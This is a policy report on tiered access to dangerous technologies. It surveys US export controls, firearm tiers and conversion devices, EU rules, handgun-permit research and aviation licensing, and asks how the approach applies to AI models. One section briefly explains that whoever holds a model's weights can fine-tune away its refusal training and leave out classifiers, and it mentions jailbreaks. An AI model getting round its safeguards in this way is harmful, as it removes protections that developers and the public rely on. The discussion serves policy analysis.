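# Tiered access to dangerous technologies, and whether it can work for AI

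## How access to a technology is divided into tiers

Tiered access means splitting a technology into grades and attaching different conditions to each. In most of the United States, for example, an adult who passes a background check can buy a new hunting rifle from a shop, but federal law bars private ownership of newly made machine guns. Both weapons can kill, and the law distinguishes them by mechanism. The ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, defines a machine gun in its import rules as a firearm that shoots automatically or whose design lets it do so. Governments grade aircraft, satellite services, computer chips and encryption software in similar ways. In 2026 AI companies and the US government began to grade the most capable AI models too, but it is still unclear how well the method works for AI.

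A tier is a class of product, user or use with its own conditions of access. Whoever decides on access at a given tier is its gatekeeper, which may be a regulator, a gun dealer, an exporter or an AI company. Tiers appeal to lawmakers mainly where a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses, or both civilian and military ones. With guns, for example, tiers let lawmakers restrict machine guns without banning hunting rifles. Tiers work only while they stay separate, and much of the trouble in practice comes from conversion, which means turning a lower-tier item into the equivalent of a higher-tier one.

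### Four places to draw a line

Any gatekeeper can limit access to a technology by four things: its design or performance, its destination, its user and its use. These closely match the first questions that companies are told to answer about a sale by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* opens by listing what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It adds a fifth question, about what else the customer does, to cover people who finance or ship goods for weapons projects.

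A limit based on design or performance applies regardless of who owns the technology. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, a rocket or drone is a missile if it can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. A rocket that can carry at most 450 kilograms falls outside this definition. Sellers and officials can both check the number. BIS similarly defends the great length of its rules in *General Information*, arguing that vaguer criteria would leave exporters more dependent on officials' interpretations. But the number is only a proxy for danger, and an engineer who knows the threshold can design a product just below it.

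Other divisions depend on who wants access. A pilot must prove skill before getting a licence. A rifle buyer has to prove much less, and the sale goes ahead unless the background check turns up a disqualifying fact. Regulators can grade institutions too. For encryption products, BIS classes foreign public libraries, postal services and weather offices as less sensitive government customers, and police forces, finance ministries and intelligence agencies as more sensitive ones.

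Dividing access by intended use means relying on the buyer's stated plans, which the buyer may not follow. Export lawyers call the item's purpose the "end use" and the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses it the "end user" (a shipping agent does not count). Because buyers can lie, American law puts part of the burden on the seller. BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards known facts. An exporter who ships precision machine tools to a customer with no factory takes a risk, even if the order form states a civilian purpose.

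Dividing access by destination country is the simplest method to administer, but it gives the least information about any particular buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, sorted the world into three groups for the sale of advanced chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies faced almost no restriction, and most other countries faced caps that they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an understanding with Washington. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get no advanced chips. Dividing access by country encourages resale from favoured countries to excluded ones, so US controls also cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another.

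### ITAR, the EAR and the label "military"

Two sets of regulations cover most American exports of sensitive goods. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to the weapons, parts and technical data on the US Munitions List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to nearly everything else. BIS notes that the EAR, often called the dual-use rules, also cover purely civilian goods and some exclusively military ones that do not warrant ITAR treatment.

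Under the EAR, the exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. If the relevant cell is marked, the export needs a licence from BIS unless a standing exception applies. Goods not on the list fall into a catch-all category, EAR99, and can usually be exported without a licence. Exporters may classify items themselves, but they are liable for mistakes. According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR require a licence application. The bottom tier is therefore very large, and within it the government relies on sellers to notice bad customers.

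An item can move from one regime to another without itself changing. Until March 2020, a .22 calibre rifle of the sort that American shops sell over the counter was a defence article on the Munitions List. The State Department then moved it to Commerce's list, along with many other ordinary rifles and pistols, under the rule in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020). A weapon stayed on the Munitions List if it had an "inherently military function", or if it was of a common type but had features that gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. Sidearms moved to Commerce, although soldiers carry them, because they have many uses outside the armed forces. Squad automatic weapons and the M134 Minigun stayed, despite some limited civilian availability. The revised list in the Congressional Record (2019) keeps an entry for fully automatic firearms.

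Critics of the change pointed out that soldiers and police regularly use many of these guns. The department answered that military use alone was not decisive, and that it had considered overall patterns of use and availability. Others objected that availability in American gun shops was the wrong standard for a rule about sales abroad. The department agreed that availability varies between countries but said this did not mean the rifles gave a critical military advantage. The critics still had a point, because whether a rifle is "widely available" depends on the market, and the same test might well put it on the other list in a country where few civilians own guns.

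Other labels work in a similar way. BIS defines a "civil aircraft" as one listed by designation on the airworthiness lists of certain countries' aviation authorities, and a "military commodity" as, with some exceptions, one described on an American or international munitions list. Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, part of ITAR, the intended civilian or military use of an article is not by itself a factor in whether ITAR applies, so selling a listed part to a museum does not take it off the Munitions List. "Civilian" and "commercial" thus record decisions that officials or companies have made about a product, based partly on facts about it. "Military-grade" often has a weaker basis, since sellers use the phrase as they please, including for phone cases and password managers.

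The label still has consequences. After 2020, every export of the transferred firearms continued to need authorisation, now from Commerce. But gunsmiths who handled only those firearms no longer had to work out whether they needed to register with the State Department.

Export controls also apply inside the United States. Under BIS's regulation *Export*, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has exported it. This is called a deemed export, and a demonstration or a spoken briefing can be enough. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* tells laboratory staff that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule doesn't cover citizens, green-card holders or certain protected groups such as refugees. For everyone else, the EAR and ITAR treat nationality differently, according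 to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If an engineer from China has become a Canadian citizen and works in Boston on a visa, showing controlled technology to her is an export to Canada under the EAR. Under ITAR it is an export to both Canada and China, because ITAR counts every citizenship a person has ever held.

Most of these rules are public and bind everyone. When BIS puts a foreign firm on its public Entity List, for example, every exporter has to comply. But BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter, which binds only the company or university that receives it. The letter requires a licence for specific transactions, even where the published lists require none. According to guidance from BIS (2024), each letter lists the items or activities it covers and explains how officials will review applications, and ignoring one carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaching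 any other licence requirement.

The main advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. In 2022, BIS sent letters to chip companies before it published its October rule on sales to China. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that this speed comes with unfairness, because one company may have to stop selling while a competitor without a letter continues. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used the same kind of letter to restrict foreigners' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

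### What access to an AI model means

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. A model of this kind consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine how it responds. Whoever holds a copy of the weights, and enough computing power, can run the model and alter it. The AI Diffusion Rule put an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, and its legal standing has been odd ever since. The Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, and it does not enforce it. Yet BIS's published definitions still pointed to the entry for model weights in August 2026. The GAO, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit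 to Congress. (The GAO is Congress's audit office.)

Most customers of the leading companies never receive the model weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers send back answers. For years the government did not regard such remote use as an export, but it departed from that position in its letter to Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry relied on for its view that using cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

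*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) divides access to AI models into seven levels: fully closed, described in a paper, open to queries through an API, open through a "modular" API, downloadable by approved people, downloadable by anyone, and fully open. Brammer concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access, though parts of this finding rest on the judgement of an expert working group because data were scarce. She also recounts how Meta offered its LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. One week after Meta began taking requests, someone leaked the weights online. The leak in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, without Meta's consent.

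The difference matters because of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. A developer uses it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a stranger who has the weights can use it to undo that training. Refusal training is one of several safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Another is the classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. Companies also use identity verification, checking who a customer is and often the customer's employer and purpose. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Classifiers and account checks run on the company's servers and are separate from the weights, so a company can offer one model at two tiers by changing these safeguards. Someone who runs downloaded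 weights at home can leave out both the classifiers and the account checks.

### What decides whether a tier holds

The same five questions apply to gun law and AI licensing: who the gatekeeper is, what they measure, how hard it is to convert a permitted version into a restricted one, whether anyone can see misuse and withdraw access, and what substitutes a refused customer can find.

Measurement is easiest when a bench test gives the answer, as with a rocket's payload. By contrast, a committee has to judge whether a technology gives a "critical military advantage". A general-purpose AI model is closer to the second case, because its developer has to use its performance on a sample of tasks to infer what it could do in the wrong hands.

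The gatekeeper's interests matter as much as its skill. An exporter that classifies its own goods has an incentive to conclude that they need no licence, which the threat of penalties is meant to offset. Similarly, an AI company that decides who may use its strongest model earns money from each customer it admits.

Converting a lower-tier item into a higher-tier one takes parts, skill and time and carries legal risk, all of which must be weighed against the difficulty of getting the higher-tier item some other way. If conversion is easy, a tier can fail to restrict access even when the written rule is strict. It also matters whether each person must do the conversion themselves or one person can do it and share the result, as happened with the LLaMA weights.

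A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of requests and close an account the same day, whereas a gun shop sees the buyer only once. The US Commerce Department has a programme for checking on foreign recipients after a sale, but it cannot remotely switch off a machine tool. No one can recall a model's weights once copies have spread.

Refusing someone access to a technology achieves less when they can get a substitute elsewhere. The State Department justified moving ordinary rifles off the Munitions List partly on the grounds that readily available firearms give no military advantage, and one part of the EAR covers how to determine whether foreign buyers can get a controlled item elsewhere. The corresponding idea in AI policy is uplift, the ability to do harm that a tool gives someone beyond what they could get from other sources. Those sources include textbooks, search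 engines and, increasingly, open-weight models, so the uplift from a restricted model can shrink even if the model doesn't change.

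## Firearms and the line drawn at machine guns

US federal law sorts guns into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary guns, which dealers sell after a background check. The middle tier includes silencers and short-barrelled rifles, which owners had to register with the federal government until October 2026, when ATF stopped enforcing that rule. The top tier is machine guns, which civilians can still own only if the guns were lawfully registered before a cut-off date in May 1986.

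### From the gun shop to the closed registry

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of selling guns to hold a federal licence and keep a record of each sale. The buyer shows identification and fills in a form, and since 1998 dealers have used an FBI-run system to check buyers for disqualifying facts such as a felony conviction. The buyer doesn't have to give a reason for wanting the gun. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run a check, though many states do.

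Dealers therefore control access to the ordinary tier, and ATF inspects them to check that they follow the law. How strictly ATF enforces the law depends on the administration. Salon's *How Trump reversed Biden’s crackdown on gun trafficking* (2026) describes the Biden administration's June 2021 policy of revoking the licence of any dealer who wilfully broke the law. Revocations rose from fewer than 50 a year to 181 in 2023. The Trump administration repealed the policy and invited dealers who had lost their licences to reapply.

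Even an honest dealer sees only the first buyer. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* covers about 825,000 guns that police recovered in 2022 and 2023 and that ATF could link to a buyer. The buyer was the person police connected with the gun in only 13% of cases. In 56% it was someone else, and in the rest the possessor was unknown. Police recovered the guns traced in 2023 a median of 2.9 years after the last known sale by a dealer. Some of these guns had been stolen or lawfully resold, so the figures don't measure trafficking, but they show that a check at the counter reveals little about who will eventually hold the weapon.

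Congress created the registered tier with the National Firearms Act of 1934, in response to the gang violence of Prohibition. Its boundaries are mostly measurements. According to an ATF rule in the Federal Register (2026), a rifle belongs in this tier if its barrel is shorter than 16 inches, and a shotgun if its barrel is shorter than 18. The Act also covers silencers, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a catch-all category of disguised or easily hidden guns. A buyer had to send in fingerprints and a photograph, wait for ATF's approval and pay a tax of $200.

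That tax was prohibitive in 1934, when $200 was worth more than $4,000 in today's money. Congress never raised it, so inflation turned it into a modest fee. Americans own 6.4 million silencers, up from roughly 285,000 in 2010, according to an ATF count cited by The Smoking Gun, a site run by the gun-control group Everytown.

The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 closed the same registry to new civilian machine guns. Police forces and the armed forces can still buy new ones. Federally licensed dealers who pay a special occupational tax can get them to demonstrate to police departments, but cannot sell them to the public. Civilians can trade only the machine guns registered by the cut-off date, about 176,000 according to figures ATF released in 2016. With the supply fixed, prices have risen into the tens of thousands of dollars. Unlawful possession carries up to ten years in prison, and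 using a machine gun in a violent or drug-trafficking crime carries a minimum of 30.

### How a tax cut undid the registered tier

In 2025 a draft Senate budget bill would have removed everything except machine guns and destructive devices from the 1934 Act. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this did not belong in a budget bill, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2025) recounts. Congress instead cut the tax on the other items to zero from January 2026 but kept the registration requirement.

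This created a legal problem because the Supreme Court had upheld the Act in 1937 as an exercise of Congress's power to tax. Gun-rights groups and 15 Republican-led states sued, arguing that registration could not support a tax that no longer existed. James Wesley Hendrix, a federal judge in Texas, agreed on 5 August 2026. WWNO's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) explains that his ruling protected only the plaintiffs, including members of the groups that had sued. *Judge knocks down a National Firearms Act provision* (Diaz, 2026) reports that two similar lawsuits were under way in Missouri and Kentucky.

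The Justice Department did not appeal. On 9 October ATF announced that it would stop requiring approval or registration for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and the residual class anywhere in the country. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told the Associated Press that a nationwide policy would avoid a confusing patchwork of rules (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*).

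The Act itself has not changed. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* warns that unregistered items are still contraband under the statute and that a later administration could resume enforcement. An owner who takes an item off the register cannot put it back unless the Attorney General declares an amnesty. Maryland's state police say the state still requires federal approval and registration. Licensed dealers in every state must still run background checks on buyers of these items, but private sellers must do so only where state law requires it. Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, expects more people to make untraceable silencers and short-barrelled guns at home as a result.

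Registration had survived challenges based on the right to bear arms. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that silencers are "arms" under the Second Amendment but upheld a conviction under the Act. It compared registration to the concealed-carry permits that states must issue to any qualified applicant, according to The Western Journal's *SCOTUS Showdown Over Gun Suppressors Looms After Appeals Court Creates 'Circuit Split'* (2026). The Third Circuit also upheld silencer registration on 1 September. The tier failed because Congress had tied it to a tax in 1934 and then abolished the tax.

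The machine-gun tier has a different legal basis, which has so far held up in court. In the same September case, the Third Circuit affirmed the conviction of a Pennsylvania man who had thirteen automatic weapons in his house. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026) notes that the judges joined other appeals courts in treating machine guns as "dangerous and unusual" weapons, which the Second Amendment does not protect.

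Challengers also argue that Congress's power over interstate commerce doesn't cover a hobbyist who modifies a gun and keeps it in his own state. The Fifth Circuit's *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) records a 9 to 8 vote on 4 November against sending such a challenge straight to the full court. The vote was procedural and didn't decide whether the ban is valid, but Judge Andrew Oldham wrote in dissent that he knew of no historical justification for banning machine guns.

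Courts are also changing the rules for the ordinary tier of firearms. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the federal ban on buying a handgun directly from a dealer in another state (RedState, *Blockbuster 2A Win, As Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Fed Ban*, 2026). Some states also restrict semi-automatic "assault weapons", which, unlike machine guns, fire only one shot per trigger pull. The First Circuit upheld Massachusetts's ban on them in July (Birle, *First Circuit upholds Massachusetts 'assault weapons' ban*, 2026), while the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's restrictions. The Supreme Court is due to consider the issue.

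### Categories A, B and C in the European Union

The EU's Firearms Directive sets minimum rules that member states may tighten. Category A covers prohibited weapons, including automatic firearms. Weapons in category B, such as most handguns and many semi-automatic rifles, need an authorisation. Those in category C, which includes many hunting rifles, need only be declared to the authorities. In every category the owner must have a good reason for having the gun and must not be likely to endanger anyone. Authorities must review authorisations at least every five years, whereas US federal law requires no second check on the owner of an ordinary gun.

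The EU's top tier starts lower than that of the United States. Since 2017, category A has included semi-automatic rifles fitted with magazines of more than 10 rounds and semi-automatic pistols fitted with magazines of more than 20. US federal law has had no limit on magazine size since 2004. Category A also includes automatic weapons converted to semi-automatic fire, because an owner might reverse the change. Member states can make exceptions for museums, collectors and some target shooters. The Czech Republic asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the 2017 changes and lost in 2019.

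### Conversion devices and home-made guns

The main threat to the American line comes from machine-gun conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. US law treats the device as a machine gun in its own right, even when it is not attached to anything. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the number that police recovered and submitted for tracing:

| Year | Conversion devices traced | Home-made guns traced (including the devices) |
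|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 658 | 5,926 |
| 2020 | 148 | 8,504 |
| 2021 | 1,542 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 2,924 | 27,232 |
| 2023 | 5,816 | 27,490 |

The Justice Department summarises the first column as a rise of 784% and set up a task force on the devices in September 2024. The true growth is hard to know. ATF attributes the increase both to more devices and to police learning to recognise them, and the drop in 2020 suggests that reporting was erratic. CBS News reports that ATF added a tracing category for conversion devices only in 2023, the year of the largest jump. Everytown quotes an older ATF figure of 5,454 devices recovered between 2017 and 2021. That is more than double the later series' total for 2019 to 2021, and the two extra years may not explain the whole gap. In 2023 the devices were equivalent to about 1% of the 515,000 crime guns that police asked ATF to trace. ATF thinks police recover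 many more home-made weapons than they submit for tracing.

Lawfully registered machine guns, by contrast, hardly appear in crime records. ATF's director, Stephen Higgins, told Congress in 1984 that crimes with them were too rare to be a law enforcement problem. More recent official figures are hard to find, and ATF's breakdown of traced guns by type for 2022 and 2023 has no category for them. Gun-rights writers usually count two murders with registered machine guns since 1934, one by a police officer in Ohio in 1988, but that count is unofficial. The low number can't be credited to registration alone. Owners have passed a background check, given their fingerprints and, since 1986, usually paid more for one gun than most criminals would spend. A criminal who wants automatic fire has little reason to buy a registered gun when an illegal device is easier to get.

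Home-made guns create a similar problem one tier down. They usually have no serial number, so police cannot trace them to a dealer, and the maker may never have passed a background check. Police submitted 1,629 for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Most of the early ones were pistols built from commercial kits, but police increasingly find 3D-printed guns. In 2021 officers in Wisconsin searched the home of a convicted felon who was making guns in his basement and trading some for methamphetamine. They found conversion devices, silencers and a plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-grade metal detector. ATF calls this the first documented police seizure of a working 3D-printed gun that such a detector could not find. The man was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

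People can share digital gun designs as easily as they can share AI models stripped of their safeguards, but someone still has to make each gun, and police can seize it.

### What counts as the higher tier

ATF decides which tier a new product belongs in, often through letters to individual manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* notes complaints that some of these rulings contradict earlier ones, though it adds that the agency's legal reasoning may have changed. According to The Smoking Gun, ATF agreed in a settlement with Franklin Armory to class one version of the company's Antithesis rifle as an ordinary firearm, then ruled that a later version was a short-barrelled rifle that needed registration. In 2023 ATF reclassified most pistols fitted with a "stabilizing brace" as short-barrelled rifles and told owners to register them. ATF acknowledges that a federal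 court later threw out the rule nationwide.

The Supreme Court decided a larger dispute of this kind in Garland v. Cargill (2024). It concerned bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire at close to the rate of a machine gun. For about a decade ATF had told manufacturers that most bump stocks were legal. After a gunman used them in a 2017 shooting in Las Vegas that killed 60 people, ATF reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in.

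The statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The Court held, by six votes to three, that a rifle with a bump stock doesn't meet this definition, however fast it fires. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion based this conclusion on how the trigger works. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority's reading let manufacturers evade a law that Congress had passed to keep civilians from having weapons that fire this fast. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, pointed out that Congress could amend the definition.

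Both sides had a reasonable concern. With a mechanical test, owners can know in advance what is legal, which matters when the penalty is ten years in prison. But engineers also have a reason to look for a different mechanism that achieves the prohibited result. In 2025 the government settled a similar dispute over "forced reset triggers", which also speed up firing, and allowed their sale for rifles.

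Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025) concerned the lowest boundary in the system, between a firearm and a box of parts. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in 2022 ATF issued a rule applying this to some kits and unfinished frames. The rule required sellers of those kits to get a licence, mark the kits with serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, relied on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a first-time builder had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court only had to find that the statute covered some products, and it left harder cases involving less complete kits for later.

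"Readily" is the closest gun law comes to a general test of conversion. ATF's rule lists eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and expense needed, but sets no numerical cutoff. In a 1973 case about a similar phrase in the machine-gun definition, "readily restored", a federal appeals court accepted a job that would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. A court that treats both 21 minutes and a full working day as "readily" can catch many evasions, but a manufacturer cannot be sure where the limit lies. The kit rule may not survive, because a federal judge in Texas has since found that it violates the Second Amendment by conflicting with a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*.

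### The disabled rifles used in Paris

A conversion test also failed in Europe. In January 2015, three gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris. One of them, Amedy Coulibaly, murdered a police officer and then four hostages at a kosher supermarket. He had rifles that investigators traced to a shop in Slovakia, which had sold them as disabled weapons able to fire only blanks. Slovak law let adults buy such weapons without a gun licence. Someone had restored the rifles to fire live ammunition before they reached him.

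Each EU country had set its own standard for disabling guns, and disabled guns could cross borders with few checks, so a buyer could shop in whichever country had the weakest standard. In December 2015 the European Commission adopted a common standard, which took effect in April 2016. Anyone disabling a gun must make every essential part permanently unusable, and a national authority must inspect the gun, mark it and issue a certificate. The Commission revised the technical requirements in 2018 after complaints about the first version.

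The 2017 directive also closed the legal gap. A real firearm altered to fire blanks now stays in its original category, so an automatic rifle remains in category A. Properly disabled guns went into category C, and their owners must declare them. These rules work better for new sales than for old stock, because weapons disabled before April 2016 need not meet the new standard unless their owners sell them or move them to another member state.

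### Whether licensing reduces harm

Most of the evidence on licensing comes from American states that require a permit to buy a handgun. Applicants typically have to go to the police in person, and some states also require fingerprints or a safety course. Two states changed their laws in opposite directions, which gave researchers something close to a natural experiment.

Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. In a 2014 study, Daniel Webster, Cassandra Crifasi and Jon Vernick of Johns Hopkins University compared the state's homicide rates before and after the repeal with those of other states, controlling for factors such as unemployment and policing. The repeal was associated with 1.09 more gun homicides per 100,000 people a year, a rise of 23%. Homicides without guns did not change, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

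Connecticut introduced a permit law in 1995. In a 2015 study, Kara Rudolph and colleagues built a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted mix of other states that matched the real state's earlier homicide rates. Over the law's first ten years, Connecticut had about 40% fewer gun homicides than the synthetic version. Rhode Island made up most of the mix, so the result depends heavily on what happened in one small state.

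The economist John Lott, a prominent critic of gun control, objected that the Connecticut study stopped in 2005 and that the apparent benefit shrank in later years. He also argued that Missouri's homicide rate had been rising relative to the rest of the country before the repeal. A 2020 study by Alexander McCourt and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, followed both states to 2017 and partly supports the first objection. The estimate for Connecticut fell to 28%. The estimate for Missouri rose to 47%, but the longer period includes the 2014 unrest in Ferguson and the increase in killings in St. Louis that followed. On Lott's second point, a 2019 study by Raiden Hasegawa, Webster and Dylan Small compared Missouri with two groups of states, one that started with higher homicide rates and one that started with lower rates. It still found an increase after the repeal.

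Background checks without a permit requirement have a weaker record. The 2020 study found no drop in gun homicides in Maryland or Pennsylvania after they extended checks to private handgun sales. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with a synthetic control and found no change in gun homicides or suicides in the ten years after the state required checks on nearly all sales and barred people with convictions for violent misdemeanours. One plausible explanation is that a visit to the police, unlike a form at a shop counter, deters people who buy guns for someone else.

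The case for handgun permits is moderately good, though it relies on two states and largely on one research group. Researchers can't test the 1986 freeze on machine guns in the same way, because it took effect nationwide at once and left no state to compare with.

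## Aviation: pilot licences, aircraft certificates and consumer drones

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, certifies aircraft, and limits which pilots and aircraft may make a flight according to its purpose. A newly qualified private pilot can take friends up in a small aeroplane but cannot sell them tickets, and even an airline captain with 20,000 hours cannot sell seats in a plane she built herself.

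### From 20 flight hours to 1,500

The hours in this table come from *Pilot's License Requirements*, a guide by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The medical rules come from *Medical certificates*, a federal regulation in the eCFR.

| Certificate | Minimum hours | Medical check | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 20 | Driver's licence, for daytime flights | Fly light aircraft other than jets, with one passenger |
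| Recreational | 30 | Third class or BasicMed | Fly aircraft of up to 180 horsepower by day, with one passenger |
| Private | 40 | Third class or BasicMed | Fly most small aircraft with passengers, but not for pay |
| Commercial | 250 | Second class | Do paid work such as charter flights and crop dusting |
| Airline transport | 1,500 | First class for captains, second class for most first officers | Fly for an airline |

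The eCFR's *Aeronautical experience* requires a private pilot to have at least 40 hours of flight time, including at least 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. Almost all students need more, according to AOPA. Some pilots can join an airline as second in command at 21 instead of 23, and with fewer than 1,500 hours, if they trained in the armed forces or at certain schools. For any jet, or any aircraft over 12,500 pounds, the FAA also requires a "type rating", a qualification for that particular model.

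Requirements for the top tier have become stricter. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) required first officers, the second pilots in airline cockpits, to hold an airline transport certificate, which they had not needed before. They must also hold a type rating for the aircraft they fly.

Pilots need more frequent medical checks when the stakes are higher. An airline captain aged 40 or over needs a new examination every six months, while a private pilot under 40 can go five years. BasicMed is a lighter alternative for private and recreational pilots who have held a medical certificate at some point since July 2006. These pilots take a medical education course every two years and see an ordinary doctor every four.

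Sport pilots who rely on a driver's licence instead of a medical certificate largely judge their own fitness. They may not fly if they know, or have reason to know, of a condition that would make it unsafe. But anyone whose most recent application for a medical certificate failed cannot use the driver's licence route. Someone unsure whether their heart would pass the medical is therefore better off never applying, which is a drawback of combining self-declaration with an optional test.

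The FAA has meanwhile loosened the rules for the bottom tier. Since October 2025, the old limits on an aircraft's weight and airspeed no longer apply to sport pilots, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. The main limit is now on stalling speed, the lowest speed at which the wings still hold the aircraft up, which may not exceed 59 knots with the flaps retracted. The FAA also dropped a similar weight limit for manufacturers of light-sport aircraft because the limit discouraged them from adding safety equipment.

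Sport pilots may now also fly at night if they complete extra training and a medical check, but recreational pilots still may not, even though they need ten more hours to qualify.

### Certificates for aircraft and limits on paid flights

An aircraft gets a standard airworthiness certificate if it matches an FAA-approved design and is safe to operate. Airliners and most factory-built light aircraft fly on these certificates. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the certificate stays valid only while the aircraft remains on the US register and its owner has it maintained according to FAA rules. The owner must also let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request. When the aircraft changes hands, the certificate goes with it and the new owner must meet the same conditions, whereas a gun dealer's background check covers only the first buyer.

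Special certificates cover aircraft that do not meet the full standard or do not need to. The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Certificates* lists the main groups. "Restricted" aircraft do particular jobs, such as spraying crops or patrolling pipelines. "Primary" aircraft are simple machines for personal use, and "limited" ones are surplus military aircraft converted to civilian use under a type certificate. The manufacturer of a "light-sport" aircraft declares that the aircraft meets an industry standard, but the FAA still inspects it. "Experimental" aircraft, which include home-built planes, air racers and research aircraft, have no approved design or no longer match one.

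Aviation law lets an owner hold both a restricted and a standard certificate for an aircraft if simple mechanical changes are enough to convert it from one to the other. Each time the owner converts it back to carry paying passengers, the FAA or a certified mechanic must normally inspect it. The inspection makes it acceptable to allow conversion in both directions, whereas US gun law restricts the part used to convert a gun.

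The rules tighten most when passengers pay, probably because a ticket buyer has little means of judging the pilot or the aircraft. According to the FAA's *What are the differences in the types of pilot licenses (certificates)?*, a private pilot may carry passengers and make limited business use of an aeroplane, but a pilot needs a commercial certificate to be paid for flying. Nobody may carry people or goods for hire in an aircraft in the primary or limited category. Under the regulation reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*, nobody may carry them for hire in an experimental aircraft if the operation requires an airline's or charter company's certificate. The pilot must also tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

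A school that charges for flight training and supplies both the instructor and an experimental aircraft needs a "letter of deviation authority" from the FAA. It must apply at least 60 days ahead and submit a detailed training programme. An owner can still pay an instructor for lessons in her own experimental aircraft without a letter. AVweb's *Legacy Experimental Aircraft LODAs Expire Today* reports that letters issued under the old rules lapsed on 1 December 2026 and that the FAA forbade its inspectors to renew them.

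### Flying a retired fighter jet

The US civil register includes MiG-21s, MiG-29s, Harriers, F-104 Starfighters and the Sukhoi Su-27, according to the FAA's *Experimental Airworthiness Certification of Certain Former Military Aircraft* (2015). Most privately owned ex-military jets come from foreign governments that chose to sell them rather than scrap them, and the supply grew after the Cold War. The US government rarely sells its own surplus jets directly to private operators, because such a sale generally needs approval from Congress.

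Under this guidance, the owner must permanently disarm the aircraft before the FAA will certify it. This covers guns, cannons, targeting radars, electronic jammers, explosive devices and anything designed to drop from the aircraft in flight. The only exception is for approved civil research projects. The FAA says it wants to prevent accidents, such as a gun going off or someone switching on a powerful radar on the ground. The FAA's draft order *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, which it circulated for comment, is looser and would let the agency decide which systems an owner must remove or disable.

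Other agencies guard against the military risk. ATF normally has to approve the import, and customs will not release an aircraft that still has its weapons. The FAA will not issue an airworthiness certificate without the ATF paperwork. It will also refuse an aircraft if another part of the government asks it to in the interest of national defence.

An aircraft that entered the country as scrap or as a museum piece usually cannot qualify to fly later. Someone could in principle restore a museum jet, as the disabled rifles used in Paris were restored, but they would have to fly it uncertified and from an airfield where other people could see it.

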